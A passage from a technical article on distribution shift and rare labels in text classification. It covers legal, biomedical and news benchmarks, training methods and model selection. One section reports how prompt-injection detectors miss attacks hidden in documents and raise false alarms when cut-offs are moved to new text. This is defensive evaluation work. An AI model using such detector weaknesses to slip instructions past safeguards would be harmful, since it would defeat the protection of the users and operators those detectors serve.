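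In one experiment, Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job. Its accuracy was 70 percent there and 61 percent in Maryland. Their decomposition attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, with a standard error of about 1 point, and only 0.8 and 1.4 points to the two kinds of input change. They knew the cause because they had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the states. Adding it to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70 percent. An apparent change in the relation between inputs and outcomes may therefore be a change in a variable missing from the inputs.

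A second experiment tested DANN, a domain adaptation method that trains a network until its internal features can't be used to tell old inputs from new ones. With ordinary training on satellite images, accuracy fell about 7.4 points because the features changed, and hardly at all because the relation between features and labels changed. With DANN, the drop from changed features shrank to 1.7 points, but the drop from the changed relation grew to 5.3, and accuracy on the new images was no better. Fomin tried to remove information about the dataset from the features of malicious prompts, with similarly disappointing results.

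The decomposition fails if the old and new inputs do not overlap. If the old data had no phone transcripts, nobody can measure how the old classifier's errors on them have changed. Text makes this problem worse because templates, headers and site names often let the domain classifier identify the source. Suppose it gives 990 of 1,000 old reports a weight of 0.001 and the other ten a weight of 0.5. The weighted average then carries about as much information as 14 reports, and the ten with most of the weight may be unusual.

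Cai and colleagues allow coarser descriptions of the input, such as metadata or learned features, which overlap more. The company could use format, length and topic instead of the full wording. But then any change within a category, such as long narratives becoming more technical, looks like a change in the relation between inputs and labels. The method also works only for scores that average a loss over individual texts, so it cannot decompose F1 directly.

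*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) describes a simpler check, which trains two models to predict which period an example comes from, one using only the inputs and the other using both inputs and labels. If the labels help, their relation to the inputs has changed. They did not help on the paper's fraud data. The paper uses this result, together with a stable score, as evidence against concept drift, since a stable score alone does not rule it out. Neither this check nor the decomposition can separate concept shift from label shift on ambiguous texts, where the probability of each label changes with its overall frequency. That is one reason to do the label-shift calculation first.

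*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tested a toxicity classifier on CivilComments, checking whether accuracy had dropped in any subgroup containing at least 5 percent of the comments. There was strong evidence that a change in the comments had caused a drop (p = 0.00 after rounding), but no evidence that a change in how similar comments were labelled had caused one (p = 0.83). The second result doesn't prove that labelling stayed the same. The affected comments tended to discuss politics, race and identity, but a language model helped to identify these topics, so they are better treated as a possible cause to investigate than as an established one.

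### Relabelling a sample

None of these checks can show whether the labels are right. If 8 percent of the later labels were wrong at random, a classifier with a true accuracy of 80.5 percent would score about 74.5 percent. Label errors alone could account for almost all of the 6.5 points that label shift doesn't explain. They would also lower the measured recalls and make the later reports look hard for a newly trained classifier.

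To find out, the company can repeat the blind relabelling it used to compare sites, this time with a written guide and 300 random reports from each period. The two annotators should not see the classifier's output either. Suppose their agreed labels match the originals for 94 percent of the old reports and 86 percent of the later ones. The 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the later labels very probably depart from the guide more often. The company needs the old reports to tell whether 86 percent is unusual.

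Random mistakes are usually spread over many pairs of labels. If 30 of the 42 disagreements on later reports are cases that should be C under the guide but that the original annotators labeled D, someone has probably changed the rule for telling C from D. The company then has to choose between the rules. If it keeps the old one, it should correct the later labels, and the classifier may need no repair. If it adopts the new one, this is a concept shift, and the company needs to relabel the affected training reports before retraining the classifier.

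Relabelling only the reports that the classifier got wrong saves work, but it can only raise the score. Some apparent errors will turn out to be correct, while nobody checks for cases where the classifier agreed with a wrong label. Relabelling a random sample can reveal both kinds of labelling mistake, so it can move the score in either direction.

Rare labels need extra attention because even a low rate of annotation errors on a common label can create more false examples of a rare label than there are real ones. If a test set has 1,200 A reports and 20 E reports, and annotators mislabel 2 percent of the A reports as E, they add 24 false E reports. A classifier that labelled all 44 reports correctly would then have a measured recall of only about 45 percent on E. A random sample of 300 reports would contain only a handful labelled E, so the company should relabel every report labelled E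 in the test set. It should also check reports that the classifier labelled E and the annotators did not, since the annotators may have missed some real E reports.

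## Testing time shift and rare labels together

Next year's reports will differ from the ones used to train the company's classifier, and label E has only 100 training examples. Many published tests cover only the change over time, because researchers who split data by date often remove the rare labels first. Wild-Time's HuffPost task keeps the 11 news categories that occur in every year, and Holzinger and Colletti use seven broad arXiv categories. In *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation*, Liu, Han and Huang (2026) keep the 50 most frequent diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV, the 21 top-level subjects of European Union law and the 30 most frequent computer science subfields on arXiv.

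Requiring every label to occur in every period is practical, since nobody can score a label in a period that has no texts with it. But this rule removes rare labels even if nothing about them has changed. A label that averages about one text a year, at random, has only a 4 percent chance of appearing in all seven years of the HuffPost data. If it averages three texts a year, the chance is 70 percent.

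Performance can fall sharply even on labels with plenty of training data. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on older EU laws, and its macro-F1 was 67.0 on laws from the same period but 46.8 on later ones. A classifier trained on later laws scored 71.7 on those later laws. On hospital notes, the corresponding scores were 47.5, 40.7 and 65.8. The target drop is about 25 points in both cases, but the source drop is 20 points for the laws and only 7 for the notes. The experiments do not show what happens to the thousands of other labels.

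Medical coding would be a natural place to test time shift and rare labels together. MIMIC-III has many rare codes, but its publishers altered the dates to protect patients, so a chronological split is impossible. MIMIC-IV assigns each note to a three-year interval, which allows a coarse split. However, its earlier notes have ICD-9 codes and its later notes have ICD-10 codes. Researchers have to convert the old codes, and a conversion error would look like an effect of time shift.

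### Dated laws and medical articles

In 2022, Chalkidis and Søgaard tested time shift and label imbalance together on three collections, each with a small set of broad labels and a medium set of narrower ones.

| Collection | Documents | Training | Validation | Test | Labels, small set | Labels, medium set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK-LEX (UK laws) | 36,500 | 1975–2002 | 2002–2008 | 2008–2018 | 18 | 69 |
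| EUR-LEX (EU laws) | 65,000 | 1958–2010 | 2010–2012 | 2012–2016 | 20 | 100 |
| BIOASQ (biomedical articles) | 100,000 | 1964–2015 | 2015–2018 | 2018–2020 | 16 | 112 |

Even the medium label sets are coarse. The 100 EUR-LEX labels come from the 127 categories at the second level of the EU's thesaurus, while EURLEX57K uses 4,271 labels from the same thesaurus. The rare labels in this study are therefore rare compared with the others in their set, and many would count as frequent in a full vocabulary.

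The next table compares random and chronological splits for a small version of BERT trained in the ordinary way. The last column gives the change in label frequencies as a multiple of the change under a random split.

| Label set | Micro-F1, random | Micro-F1, chronological | Macro-F1, random | Macro-F1, chronological | Label change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK-LEX small | 89.3 | 80.4 | 87.5 | 75.3 | 8× |
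| UK-LEX medium | 78.2 | 69.2 | 45.6 | 36.6 | 5× |
| EUR-LEX small | 86.8 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 64.4 | 9× |
| EUR-LEX medium | 77.6 | 68.4 | 49.8 | 40.4 | 7× |
| BIOASQ small | 86.5 | 86.0 | 75.9 | 74.9 | 29× |
| BIOASQ medium | 71.9 | 68.6 | 48.2 | 47.1 | 5× |

The small BIOASQ set has by far the largest label change, yet its macro-F1 falls by only one point. Label change is measured as a multiple of the change expected by chance, which is small for a common label in samples this large. Suppose chance would move a label from 40 to 40.3 percent of articles. A change 29 times as large would move it to about 49 percent, but a classifier that has seen thousands of examples of the label will still recognise it.

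Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that the drop on BIOASQ is small because its training set is larger and most of its labels have high counts. Training set size can't be the whole explanation, because EUR-LEX has 55,000 training laws to BIOASQ's 80,000 articles, yet macro-F1 on EUR-LEX's small set fell by 12 points. Biomedical vocabulary may change more slowly than the subjects of legislation. The UK test is also harder in that six years separate the last training laws from the first test laws.

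The paper calls all this "temporal concept drift", but the distance it reports measures a change in label frequencies. It also lacks a control like Wild-Time's mixed split, so some of the drop may come from later laws being harder to classify.

The published figures are also less exact than they look. Chalkidis and Søgaard trained each model three times and reported the test score of the run that did best on validation data. Some baseline scores differ between their tables. With ordinary training, macro-F1 on the medium EUR-LEX set is 40.4 in the comparison of splits and 40.7 in the comparison of training methods. Micro-F1 on the medium UK-LEX set is 69.2 in the first and 66.7 in the second.

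The validation results seem to contain an error as well. The three runs of ordinary training on the medium UK-LEX set have a mean macro-F1 of 27.7 and a standard deviation of 19.6, which would result from two scores of about 41.5 and one zero. Micro-F1 in the same runs varied by only 0.3, so the zero is probably a recording error rather than a failed run.

### Whether time hurts rare labels more

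These results don't show whether time shift hurts rare labels more than common ones. On the medium sets of laws, micro-F1 and macro-F1 both fall by about 9 points, which is a relative drop of about 12 percent for micro-F1 and 19 percent for macro-F1. Chalkidis and Søgaard score frequent and rare labels separately only under the chronological split, so there are no random-split scores for each group to compare against.

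The company could answer the question for its own classifier by measuring the target drop separately for common and rare labels. Each label needs the same number of reports in the old and new training sets. Otherwise the newer classifier would do better on E just because E has become five times as common.

Suppose the old classifier finds 80 percent of the reports labelled A, B or C and 30 percent of those labelled D or E, while the new one finds 84 and 42 percent. Older training data therefore lowers recall by 4 points on the common labels and 12 on the rare ones. With 300 D and E reports in the test set, a 12-point difference on those labels is unlikely to be due to chance, but a 4-point difference could easily be.

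### Changing the loss function

Chalkidis and Søgaard next compared ordinary training, or ERM, with seven alternatives on the chronological splits. A classifier learns by adjusting itself to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its probabilities are from the right labels. It makes each adjustment after processing a batch of texts. If a batch has N texts and L(x_i) is the loss on text i, ERM minimises

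L_ERM = (1/N) × Σ L(x_i)

If only one text in 1,000 has a certain label, the classifier can keep this average low by never assigning the label.

Oversampling leaves the formula unchanged but draws about the same number of texts for each label in every batch. Frequent labels still appear more often than rare ones, because texts with rare labels often have frequent ones too.

The researchers who devised most of the other methods wanted a classifier to work equally well for different groups, such as the authors' genders. Chalkidis and Søgaard treat each label as a group. Write L(g) for the average loss over the texts in a batch that have label g, and G for the number of labels. The simplest method, Group Uniform, minimises the plain average of the L(g). Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) gives each label a weight and updates it after every batch:

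L_DRO = Σ w_g × L(g)

new w_g = old w_g × e^L(g) / W

W is chosen so that the weights add up to one. A label with a high loss gains weight, which should focus training on the labels the classifier handles worst.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features of the text for which one and the same decision rule is best in every group:

L_IRM = (1/G) × Σ [L(g) + λ × P(g)]

The penalty P(g) is large if a different rule would work better on the texts with label g, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

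Spectral decoupling does without group losses. It penalises large raw scores, the numbers that the classifier converts into probabilities:

L_SD = L_ERM + λ × (1/N) × Σ ŷ_i²

A raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50 percent, and a score of −5 to 0.7 percent. Since nearly all texts lack a rare label, ordinary training pushes the label's score far below zero for almost every text. The squared term limits this because it grows from 4 at a score of −2 to 25 at −5.

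V-REx and Deep CORAL add other penalties to ERM. V-REx penalises differences in loss between labels, and Deep CORAL penalises differences between labels in the mean and covariance of their texts' features.

### What the methods did for rare labels

Chalkidis and Søgaard counted the less frequent half of each medium label set as the tail. The table gives macro-F1 on those labels.

| Training method | UK-LEX | EUR-LEX | BIOASQ |
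|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.0 | 19.4 | 33.6 |
| Oversampling | 29.8 | 45.4 | 40.2 |
| Group Uniform | 51.7 | 38.5 | 44.0 |
| Group DRO | 10.6 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Deep CORAL | 48.4 | 30.4 | 46.5 |
| V-REx | 50.7 | 36.8 | 39.4 |
| IRM | 56.3 | 45.1 | 48.2 |
| Spectral decoupling | 57.2 | 41.1 | 43.4 |

On EUR-LEX, IRM raised the tail score from 19.4 to 45.1, and macro-F1 on frequent labels also rose, from 61.9 to 64.4. But all the methods below oversampling in the table also use balanced batches, so oversampling is the right baseline for the new loss functions. Oversampling alone reached a tail score of 45.4 on EUR-LEX. The paper's claim that IRM and spectral decoupling beat sampling-based methods on rare labels therefore holds for UK-LEX and BIOASQ but not for EUR-LEX.

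Much of the gain may also come from where the scores fall relative to the decision threshold. Chalkidis and Søgaard also report R-precision, which needs no threshold. For a text with R correct labels, it is the share of the R highest-scored labels that are correct. On the UK-LEX tail, IRM raised R-precision only from 76.2 to 80.3, while micro-F1 on the same labels rose from 38.4 to 62.2. The ordinary classifier apparently ranked the right rare labels above most wrong ones but scored them too low to assign them. The paper doesn't mention tuning the thresholds. Lower thresholds for rare labels might have produced much of the gain without a new loss function, and anyone repeating the study should include that comparison.

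It is also unclear whether these methods help with time shift specifically. Chalkidis and Søgaard also tested them on a random split of MIMIC-III with 184 groups of codes. The micro-F1 and macro-F1 column headings seem to be swapped. If so, macro-F1 was 10.3 with ERM, 18.3 with IRM and 3.8 with Group DRO. The pattern is the same as in the dated collections, even though a random split has no time shift. The methods may therefore address label imbalance and work about equally well with or without time shift.

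#### Why Group DRO failed

Group DRO is meant to favour the labels a classifier handles worst, but it nearly erased them. Chalkidis and Søgaard attribute this to how the method updates its label weights. A batch has 64 texts, so it usually can't include all 112 BIOASQ labels. A label missing from a batch has no loss there, so its weight doesn't grow, while the weights of the labels present do. Rescaling the weights to add up to one then shrinks the missing label's share.

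Suppose two labels start with equal weights. One appears in every batch with a loss of 0.3, and the other in every tenth batch with a loss of 1. After ten batches, the first weight has grown by a factor of e^3 and the second by a factor of e, so the second label has 12 percent of the total weight. After 50 batches, it has about 0.005 percent, even though its loss is more than three times as high.

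This account fits the small label sets, where each batch had at least four texts per label and Group DRO scored within two points of ERM. It fits the medium UK-LEX set less well. A batch of 64 texts could include nearly all of that set's 69 labels, but Group DRO still did worse than ERM on the tail.

#### A separate view of the text for each label

An ordinary BERT classifier condenses a document into a single list of numbers and bases every label decision on it. Chalkidis and Søgaard also tried label-wise attention, which builds a separate summary of the document for each label. For label l, the model gives every word t a weight a_lt, with the weights adding up to one, and takes a weighted average of the words' features v_t:

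d_l = Σ_t a_lt × v_t

The decision on a fisheries label can then depend mainly on a few words about fishing in a long trade law. A single summary of the law might lose those words.

With label-wise attention, ERM's macro-F1 on the EUR-LEX tail rose from 19.4 to 33.7, while IRM's fell slightly, from 45.1 to 42.8. Over all 100 labels, the gap between ERM and the best of the seven alternatives shrank from 14 to 6 points, so the special loss functions had partly been making up for a weakness of the architecture. Label-wise attention made a greater difference with 500 labels from the thesaurus's third level, where plain BERT with ordinary training scored zero and adding label-wise attention raised the score by about 20 points. A comparison of training methods on one architecture may therefore not hold for another.

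### Rare topics in later news stories

*Causal Invariance and Counterfactual Learning Driven Cooperative Game for Multi-Label Classification* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent test on RCV1, the collection of Reuters stories. It uses the earliest 75 percent of articles for training and in-distribution scores, and the latest 25 percent to test under time shift. On the later articles, RoBERTa's F1 on rare labels fell by 16.4 points, and its mean average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks correct answers above wrong ones, fell by 13.1. For the paper's proposed method, the drops were 7.4 and 4.2 points.

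Their method includes a loss that trains the classifier to give a text and a reworded version of it similar internal features. The rewording replaces words with synonyms or translates the text into another language and back. The method also gives rare labels more weight, in inverse proportion to the fourth root of their frequency. In the incident reports, E is 60 times rarer than A, so it would get 2.8 times the weight. Without the loss for reworded texts, the method's performance again dropped much more on later stories.

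In both cases, the rare-label score fell about 3 points more than average precision. This is weak evidence that time shift hurts rare labels more, because the two scores are on different scales and Fan and colleagues give no F1 for frequent labels. They also do not say which labels count as rare in this test, and the cutoff greatly affects the score in their other experiments. On the DBpedia collection, their method scores 62.9 if the least frequent 30 percent of labels count as rare and 52.9 if 40 percent do. Another table for DBpedia gives a rare-label F1 of 78.2 without stating the cutoff.

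Even the rarest RCV1 topics probably had a lot of training data. The labels that Henning and colleagues counted as rare averaged almost 1,600 test stories each. If Fan and colleagues used the full collection, three quarters of those stories, or more than 1,000 per label, would be available for training. The RCV1 stories also cover only the year to August 1997. A drop of 16 points over a few months is much steeper than the declines in most of the chronological tests described earlier, so the experiment is worth repeating independently with several training runs.

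### Labels that are rare in only some domains

Testing on a held-out site can combine domain shift with rare labels, just as testing on a later year can. *WILDS* and similar benchmarks test models on unseen domains, but *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond* (2022) observes that earlier research on this problem had not examined label imbalance within and between domains. Label counts pooled across sites hide this imbalance. If one site supplies most of the E reports, the classifier may learn to associate that site's writing style with E. Its overall recall on E could then be good even if its recall is close to zero at seven of the eight sites.

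A benchmark with several domains should therefore publish a table of label counts by domain. It could also report recall on the rare label E separately for sites that supplied many E reports and sites that supplied few. Computer vision researchers have begun to include such cases when they evaluate adaptation methods. *SPA++* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, covers long-tailed data and shifts between subgroups.

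### Prompted language models

A large language model can assign a label from its name or a few examples, so a shortage of training data might affect it less. *Event Detection with a Context-Aware Encoder and LoRA for Improved Performance* (Al Monsur, Bommisetty and Kim, 2026) tested this on event detection, the task of finding the words that express an event and identifying the event's type. Its main dataset, MAVEN, has 118,732 event mentions of 168 types from Wikipedia articles.

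Without labelled examples in the prompt, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had a micro-F1 of 36.1 and a macro-F1 of 24.1. Adding examples raised its micro-F1 to 64.0 and its macro-F1 to 54.1. The best fine-tuned model had a macro-F1 of 62.1. RoBERTa-base, which dates from 2019, reached 61.4 after ordinary fine-tuning, so the much newer models had almost no advantage. The fine-tuned models consistently did worst on the types with the fewest mentions.

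The macro-F1 scores of the prompted models are not comparable with each other. Al Monsur and colleagues define macro-F1 as the average of the F1 scores for each type, but their scores for prompts with examples all match the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall to within a few hundredths of a point. Their scores for prompts without examples and for fine-tuned models do not match it. Using the harmonic mean for every model gives 48.6 without examples, 54.1 with examples and 63.3 for the best fine-tuned model. The benefit of examples then shrinks from 30 points to 5 or 6, and fine-tuning leads prompting with examples by about 9 points instead of 8.

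On RAMS, a set of news articles with 9,124 mentions of 139 event types, fine-tuning had much less of an advantage. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 scored about 28 with examples in the prompt, and most of the fine-tuned models scored between 24 and 31. RAMS averages 66 mentions per type, including those needed for testing, so fine-tuned models have little to learn from. The prompted models also invented event types that were not on the list, a mistake that an ordinary classifier cannot make.

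None of this tests time shift, and Al Monsur and colleagues used a single split. The prompted models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came out around 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the much more capable models of 2026. Testing a current model on rare labels and later texts together would require texts from after its training data ends, with enough examples of each group of rare labels. Such a test should also separate two kinds of new label, because a model's training data may describe a disease that the hospital has never coded, but only the prompt can supply the meaning of a category that the company invented last month.

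### How validation data and tuning choose the winner

A robust training method usually has settings, such as λ in the formulas above, and somebody has to choose them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method for unseen domains is incomplete without a rule for making this choice. They describe three rules:

- **Validation data from the training domains.** This is cheap and assumes that new domains will resemble the old ones.
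- **Leaving out each training domain in turn.** The winning setting is the one with the best average on the domains left out, and a final model then trains on all of them.
- **Validation data from the test domain.** This shows what a method could do with the right settings, but users would not have such data when they need to choose.

The rule for selecting a model can change which classifier is chosen. Suppose one version of the incident classifier scores 88 percent on held-out reports from the training period and 74 percent on later ones, while another scores 86 and 77. The company would choose the first version if it used validation data from the training period, but the second if it used data from a later period. Holding out each domain in turn avoids relying entirely on familiar data but requires more training runs. With seven training sites and 20 settings, the company would have to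 train 140 classifiers before the final one.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow the third rule only as a separate, clearly marked comparison with limited access to the test domain. In their experiments, each method could be evaluated on its validation data 20 times, once for each setting, and trained for a fixed number of steps. Fixing the number of steps kept researchers from stopping training when the model performed best on the test domain.

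The amount of tuning matters as much as the rule. If two methods are equally good and their results vary between settings with a standard deviation of one point, a team that tries 20 settings of one method and can identify the best will score almost 1.9 points higher on average than a team that tries one random setting of the other. Most of the remedies Fomin tried on prompt detectors changed the result by less than that.

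To make the comparison fair, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave nine methods the same 20-trial search on seven image datasets. They repeated the study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, which meant training 45,900 networks. Carefully tuned ERM matched the best of the specialised methods. It also beat earlier published results, for example by 85.7 to 84.5 percent on a dataset of photos and drawings. The comparison with published results favours ERM, because much of the earlier work on this dataset used a smaller network, but it still suggests that some of the published differences between methods came from the network and the tuning.

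Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, made a similar comparison for shifts in the mix of subgroups. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and health records. The methods helped with only some kinds of subgroup shift. Researchers often choose settings by accuracy on the worst group, which requires a group label for every validation example. Choosing by accuracy on the worst class, which needs only class labels, worked surprisingly well. The study also found that improving accuracy on the worst group can make other important scores worse.

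Li and colleagues chose model settings for CivilComments by accuracy on in-distribution validation data, weighting both classes equally and using no group information. Under this rule, simply balancing toxic and harmless comments raised accuracy on the worst group from 53.3 percent with ERM to 58.1 percent, but lowered in-distribution accuracy by half a point. Of two older methods that try to find difficult examples automatically, one reached 55.6 percent on the worst group and the other 49.4 percent, below ERM.

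Choosing settings by recall on the worst class is hard with thousands of labels. Almost every classifier will miss all the validation examples of some label and score zero, which leaves no basis for choosing between them. The company has only five labels, but if it sets aside 10 E reports for validation, each one changes recall on E by 10 points. It would do better to choose settings by average recall on D and E, using reports from after the training period, and to give every method the same number of trials.

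## From a benchmark score to performance in use

Suppose the company has chosen its settings on later reports, and the classifier does well on the final test. Its managers now want to know how it will perform in use. People commonly draw five conclusions from a good score, and the company should check each one before relying on the classifier.

### "Precision will hold"

Imagine a detector that looks for one kind of text and has a recall of 90 percent. Its false-positive rate, the share of all other texts that it wrongly flags, is 1 percent. Let π be the base rate, the share of texts that really are of the kind it looks for. Correct alarms then make up recall × π of all texts, and false alarms make up the false-positive rate × (1 − π), so

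precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π))

The table applies this to 100,000 texts.

| Base rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 0.15 |

The detector is the same in every row. At the lowest base rate, most alarms are false because there are 999 negative texts for every positive one. This may be acceptable if a safety officer reads each flagged report, since the officer would read 1,089 reports instead of 100,000, but it would be unacceptable if the system blocked every flagged text automatically.

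To reach 90 percent precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01 percent. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would require no false positives on about 30,000 negative test texts, and few benchmarks have that many.

Many test sets contain roughly equal numbers of positive and negative cases. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested prompt injection detectors on a set in which 53 percent of the prompts were attacks. The best detector they trained, a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, had an F1 of 0.988 and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of harmless prompts. If only 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 7 percent of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

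All these calculations assume pure label shift, under which recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. In practice, both can change when the texts change.

### "The threshold will transfer"

Fomin's best cut-offs for malicious prompts varied widely between datasets, which suggests that a cut-off chosen on familiar text may work badly on other text. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested this with three published prompt-injection detectors. Biswas set each detector's cut-off to flag 1 percent of 399 harmless prompts from one dataset and kept it for all other texts. Each cell in the table gives the share of attacks missed, followed by the share of harmless texts flagged.

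| Test texts | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset used to set the cut-off | 55% / 1% | 53% / 1% | 84% / 1% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 14% / 1% | 1% / 17% | 8% / 20% |
| Documents, some with harmful instructions | 65% / 40% | 22% / 14.5% | 90% / 3% |
| Documents, some with instructions that change the task | 69% / 40% | 69% / 14.5% | 97% / 3% |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious words | no attacks / 46% | no attacks / 19% | no attacks / 13% |

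The detectors already missed more than half of the attacks in the dataset used to set the cut-off, so the change of text cannot explain all the misses. The false-alarm rate is better evidence that the cut-off didn't transfer, since it started at 1 percent by design and rose as high as 46 percent. Shire and Kim say the prompts in the last row are machine-generated, so ordinary users may see a different rate.

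A new cut-off would help in some of these cases. On jailbreak prompts, the larger Prompt-Guard detector had an AUC of 0.993, so it ranked nearly all attacks above the harmless prompts, and a higher cut-off would probably remove most of its false alarms. On the documents, ProtectAI-v2 had an AUC of 0.42 to 0.44, so it ranked harmless documents above attacks more often than not, and no cut-off can fix that ranking.

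Biswas also reports that the detectors are almost certain when they miss an attack, measured as one minus the score, averaged over missed attacks. This average was at least 0.99 wherever there were enough misses to compute it. But a missed attack must score below the cut-off, and the cut-offs were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021, so the average had to be at least about 0.97 for every detector and at least 0.996 for the larger Prompt-Guard.

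The average score over all attacks is more informative than the ordinary calibration error, which pools attacks and harmless documents. The larger Prompt-Guard caught 78 percent of the harmful instructions in documents, but its average score for them was only 0.09. A user who read the score as the probability of an attack would trust most of these documents. The pooled calibration error was still only 0.06, because the test had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. A detector that scored everything as zero would have had an error of 0.07.

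#### Medical, legal, finance and code text

Shire and Kim trained detectors on general prompts and tested them on text from four specialised domains, with 250 harmless texts and 250 attacks in each. The table compares DistilBERT, averaged over five training runs, with logistic regression on words and word pairs. Both use a cut-off of 0.5.

| Domain | False alarms, logistic regression | False alarms, DistilBERT | Recall, logistic regression | Recall, DistilBERT |
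|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.0% | 0.2% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Legal | 25.2% | 25.4% | 96.8% | 99.2% |
| Finance | 1.2% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Code | 0.4% | 2.9% | 91.6% | 43.5% |

Averaging over the four domains would hide that both detectors flagged about a quarter of the harmless legal texts and that DistilBERT missed more than half of the attacks in the code domain. DistilBERT's false-alarm rate on legal text averaged 25.4 percent, but its standard deviation between training runs was 20 percentage points, so the average is a poor forecast for any single trained model.

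The harmless texts came from existing collections, such as judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, but the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote all the attacks. Recall was therefore measured only on attacks in one model's style, and a detector might distinguish some of them from the harmless texts by that style alone. GPT-4o-mini had also paraphrased the harmless prompts in the main training and test sets, so the 1.2 percent false-positive rate above was not measured on text as people wrote it.

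The best cut-off on validation data varied widely between training runs. For DeBERTa-v3, it was 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904 in five runs. Someone who retrains the same model therefore can't rely on a published cut-off. The variation hardly affected F1 on familiar prompts, because few of them had scores between these values.

Shire and Kim then collected 872 harmless prompts on topics such as security and system instructions from public datasets. With a cut-off of 0.5, DeBERTa-v3 wrongly flagged 31 percent of them. They tried every cut-off for their three trained detectors, and the lowest rates that kept F1 at 0.95 or above on the main test were 23 to 28 percent, well over their 10 percent limit. In one run on a larger set of such prompts, DeBERTa-v3 gave 32 percent a score of at least 0.9 and only 5 percent a score between 0.1 and 0.9, so raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 would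 have removed few false alarms.

Training on extra harmless prompts about security nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had written for the test, but many remained on prompts from public datasets. If the benchmark had contained only the researchers' own prompts, the problem would have seemed solved.

Shire and Kim chose these prompts by topic, so the 31 percent false-positive rate does not apply to all traffic. If 2 percent of a company's harmless prompts resembled them and the rest resembled the main test set, the overall false-positive rate would be about 1.8 percent. The rate could be many times higher for a firm that sells security software, since more of its harmless prompts may resemble them.

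### "A better in-distribution score means a better out-of-distribution score"

This is often true. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues compared many image classifiers on pairs of test sets, one in-distribution and one out-of-distribution. For many pairs, the results lay close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left:

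probit(OOD accuracy) ≈ a × probit(ID accuracy) + b

The values of a and b depend on the pair of test sets. Suppose a is 1 and b is −0.5. A classifier with 84 percent accuracy in-distribution would then reach about 69 percent out-of-distribution, and one with 97.7 percent would reach about 93 percent. The better classifier therefore also has the smaller drop in accuracy.

Estimating the line takes several classifiers and labelled data from the new domain, so it can't replace an OOD test. The line does help in judging a training method meant to improve robustness. If the method raises both scores along the line, it has made the classifier better in general, and only a result above the line suggests particular resistance to the shift. Miller and colleagues also found pairs of datasets with a much weaker relation between the scores, including one with tissue images from different hospitals.

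The 2023 paper that introduced BOSS found three patterns in how out-of-distribution (OOD) performance changes with in-distribution (ID) performance on language tasks. For some pairs of datasets, the relationship was a straight line. For others, the line bent, so the same ID gain came with a larger or smaller OOD gain after the bend. In the third pattern, OOD performance first fell and then rose as ID performance improved. Someone who tested only the weaker models on such a pair would conclude that improving ID performance hurts OOD performance.

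In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Damien Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies could miss inverse relations because they examined too narrow a selection of models. Researchers who keep only the models with the best ID scores discard those with somewhat lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy. Similarly, the generative classifier that Li and colleagues tested on CivilComments had lower accuracy overall but higher accuracy on the worst group.

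Models with similar in-distribution scores can also differ widely on other data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. All scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard test. On sentences with subject and object swapped, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

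Rankings can reverse across ordinary domains too. In Shire and Kim's experiments, DistilBERT had a higher F1 than logistic regression on familiar prompts (0.983 to 0.966) but a lower one on the four specialised domains (0.889 to 0.951). The company can use in-distribution scores to discard clearly weak classifiers, but it should compare the remaining ones on later reports.

### "The average drop tells us what to expect"

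Wild-Time includes only datasets with a substantial performance drop, so its average doesn't estimate how common or how large such drops are elsewhere. Suppose there were 20 suitable datasets, 15 with a drop of 1 point and 5 with a drop of 10 points. A benchmark made up of only those 5 would have an average drop of 10 points, although the average over all 20 is 3.25.

Yao and colleagues also required the decline to be gradual. This rule may exclude changes worse than any in Wild-Time, such as a new reporting form that replaces the old one overnight. The average decline could therefore be too high for a company whose reports change slowly and too low for one about to reorganise.

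To learn how common performance drops are, researchers would have to choose datasets by a rule that doesn't depend on the results, test them all, and publish all the results, including those that show no drop. The company can get a more relevant figure by splitting its own reports at several dates.

### "Validation predicted the test"

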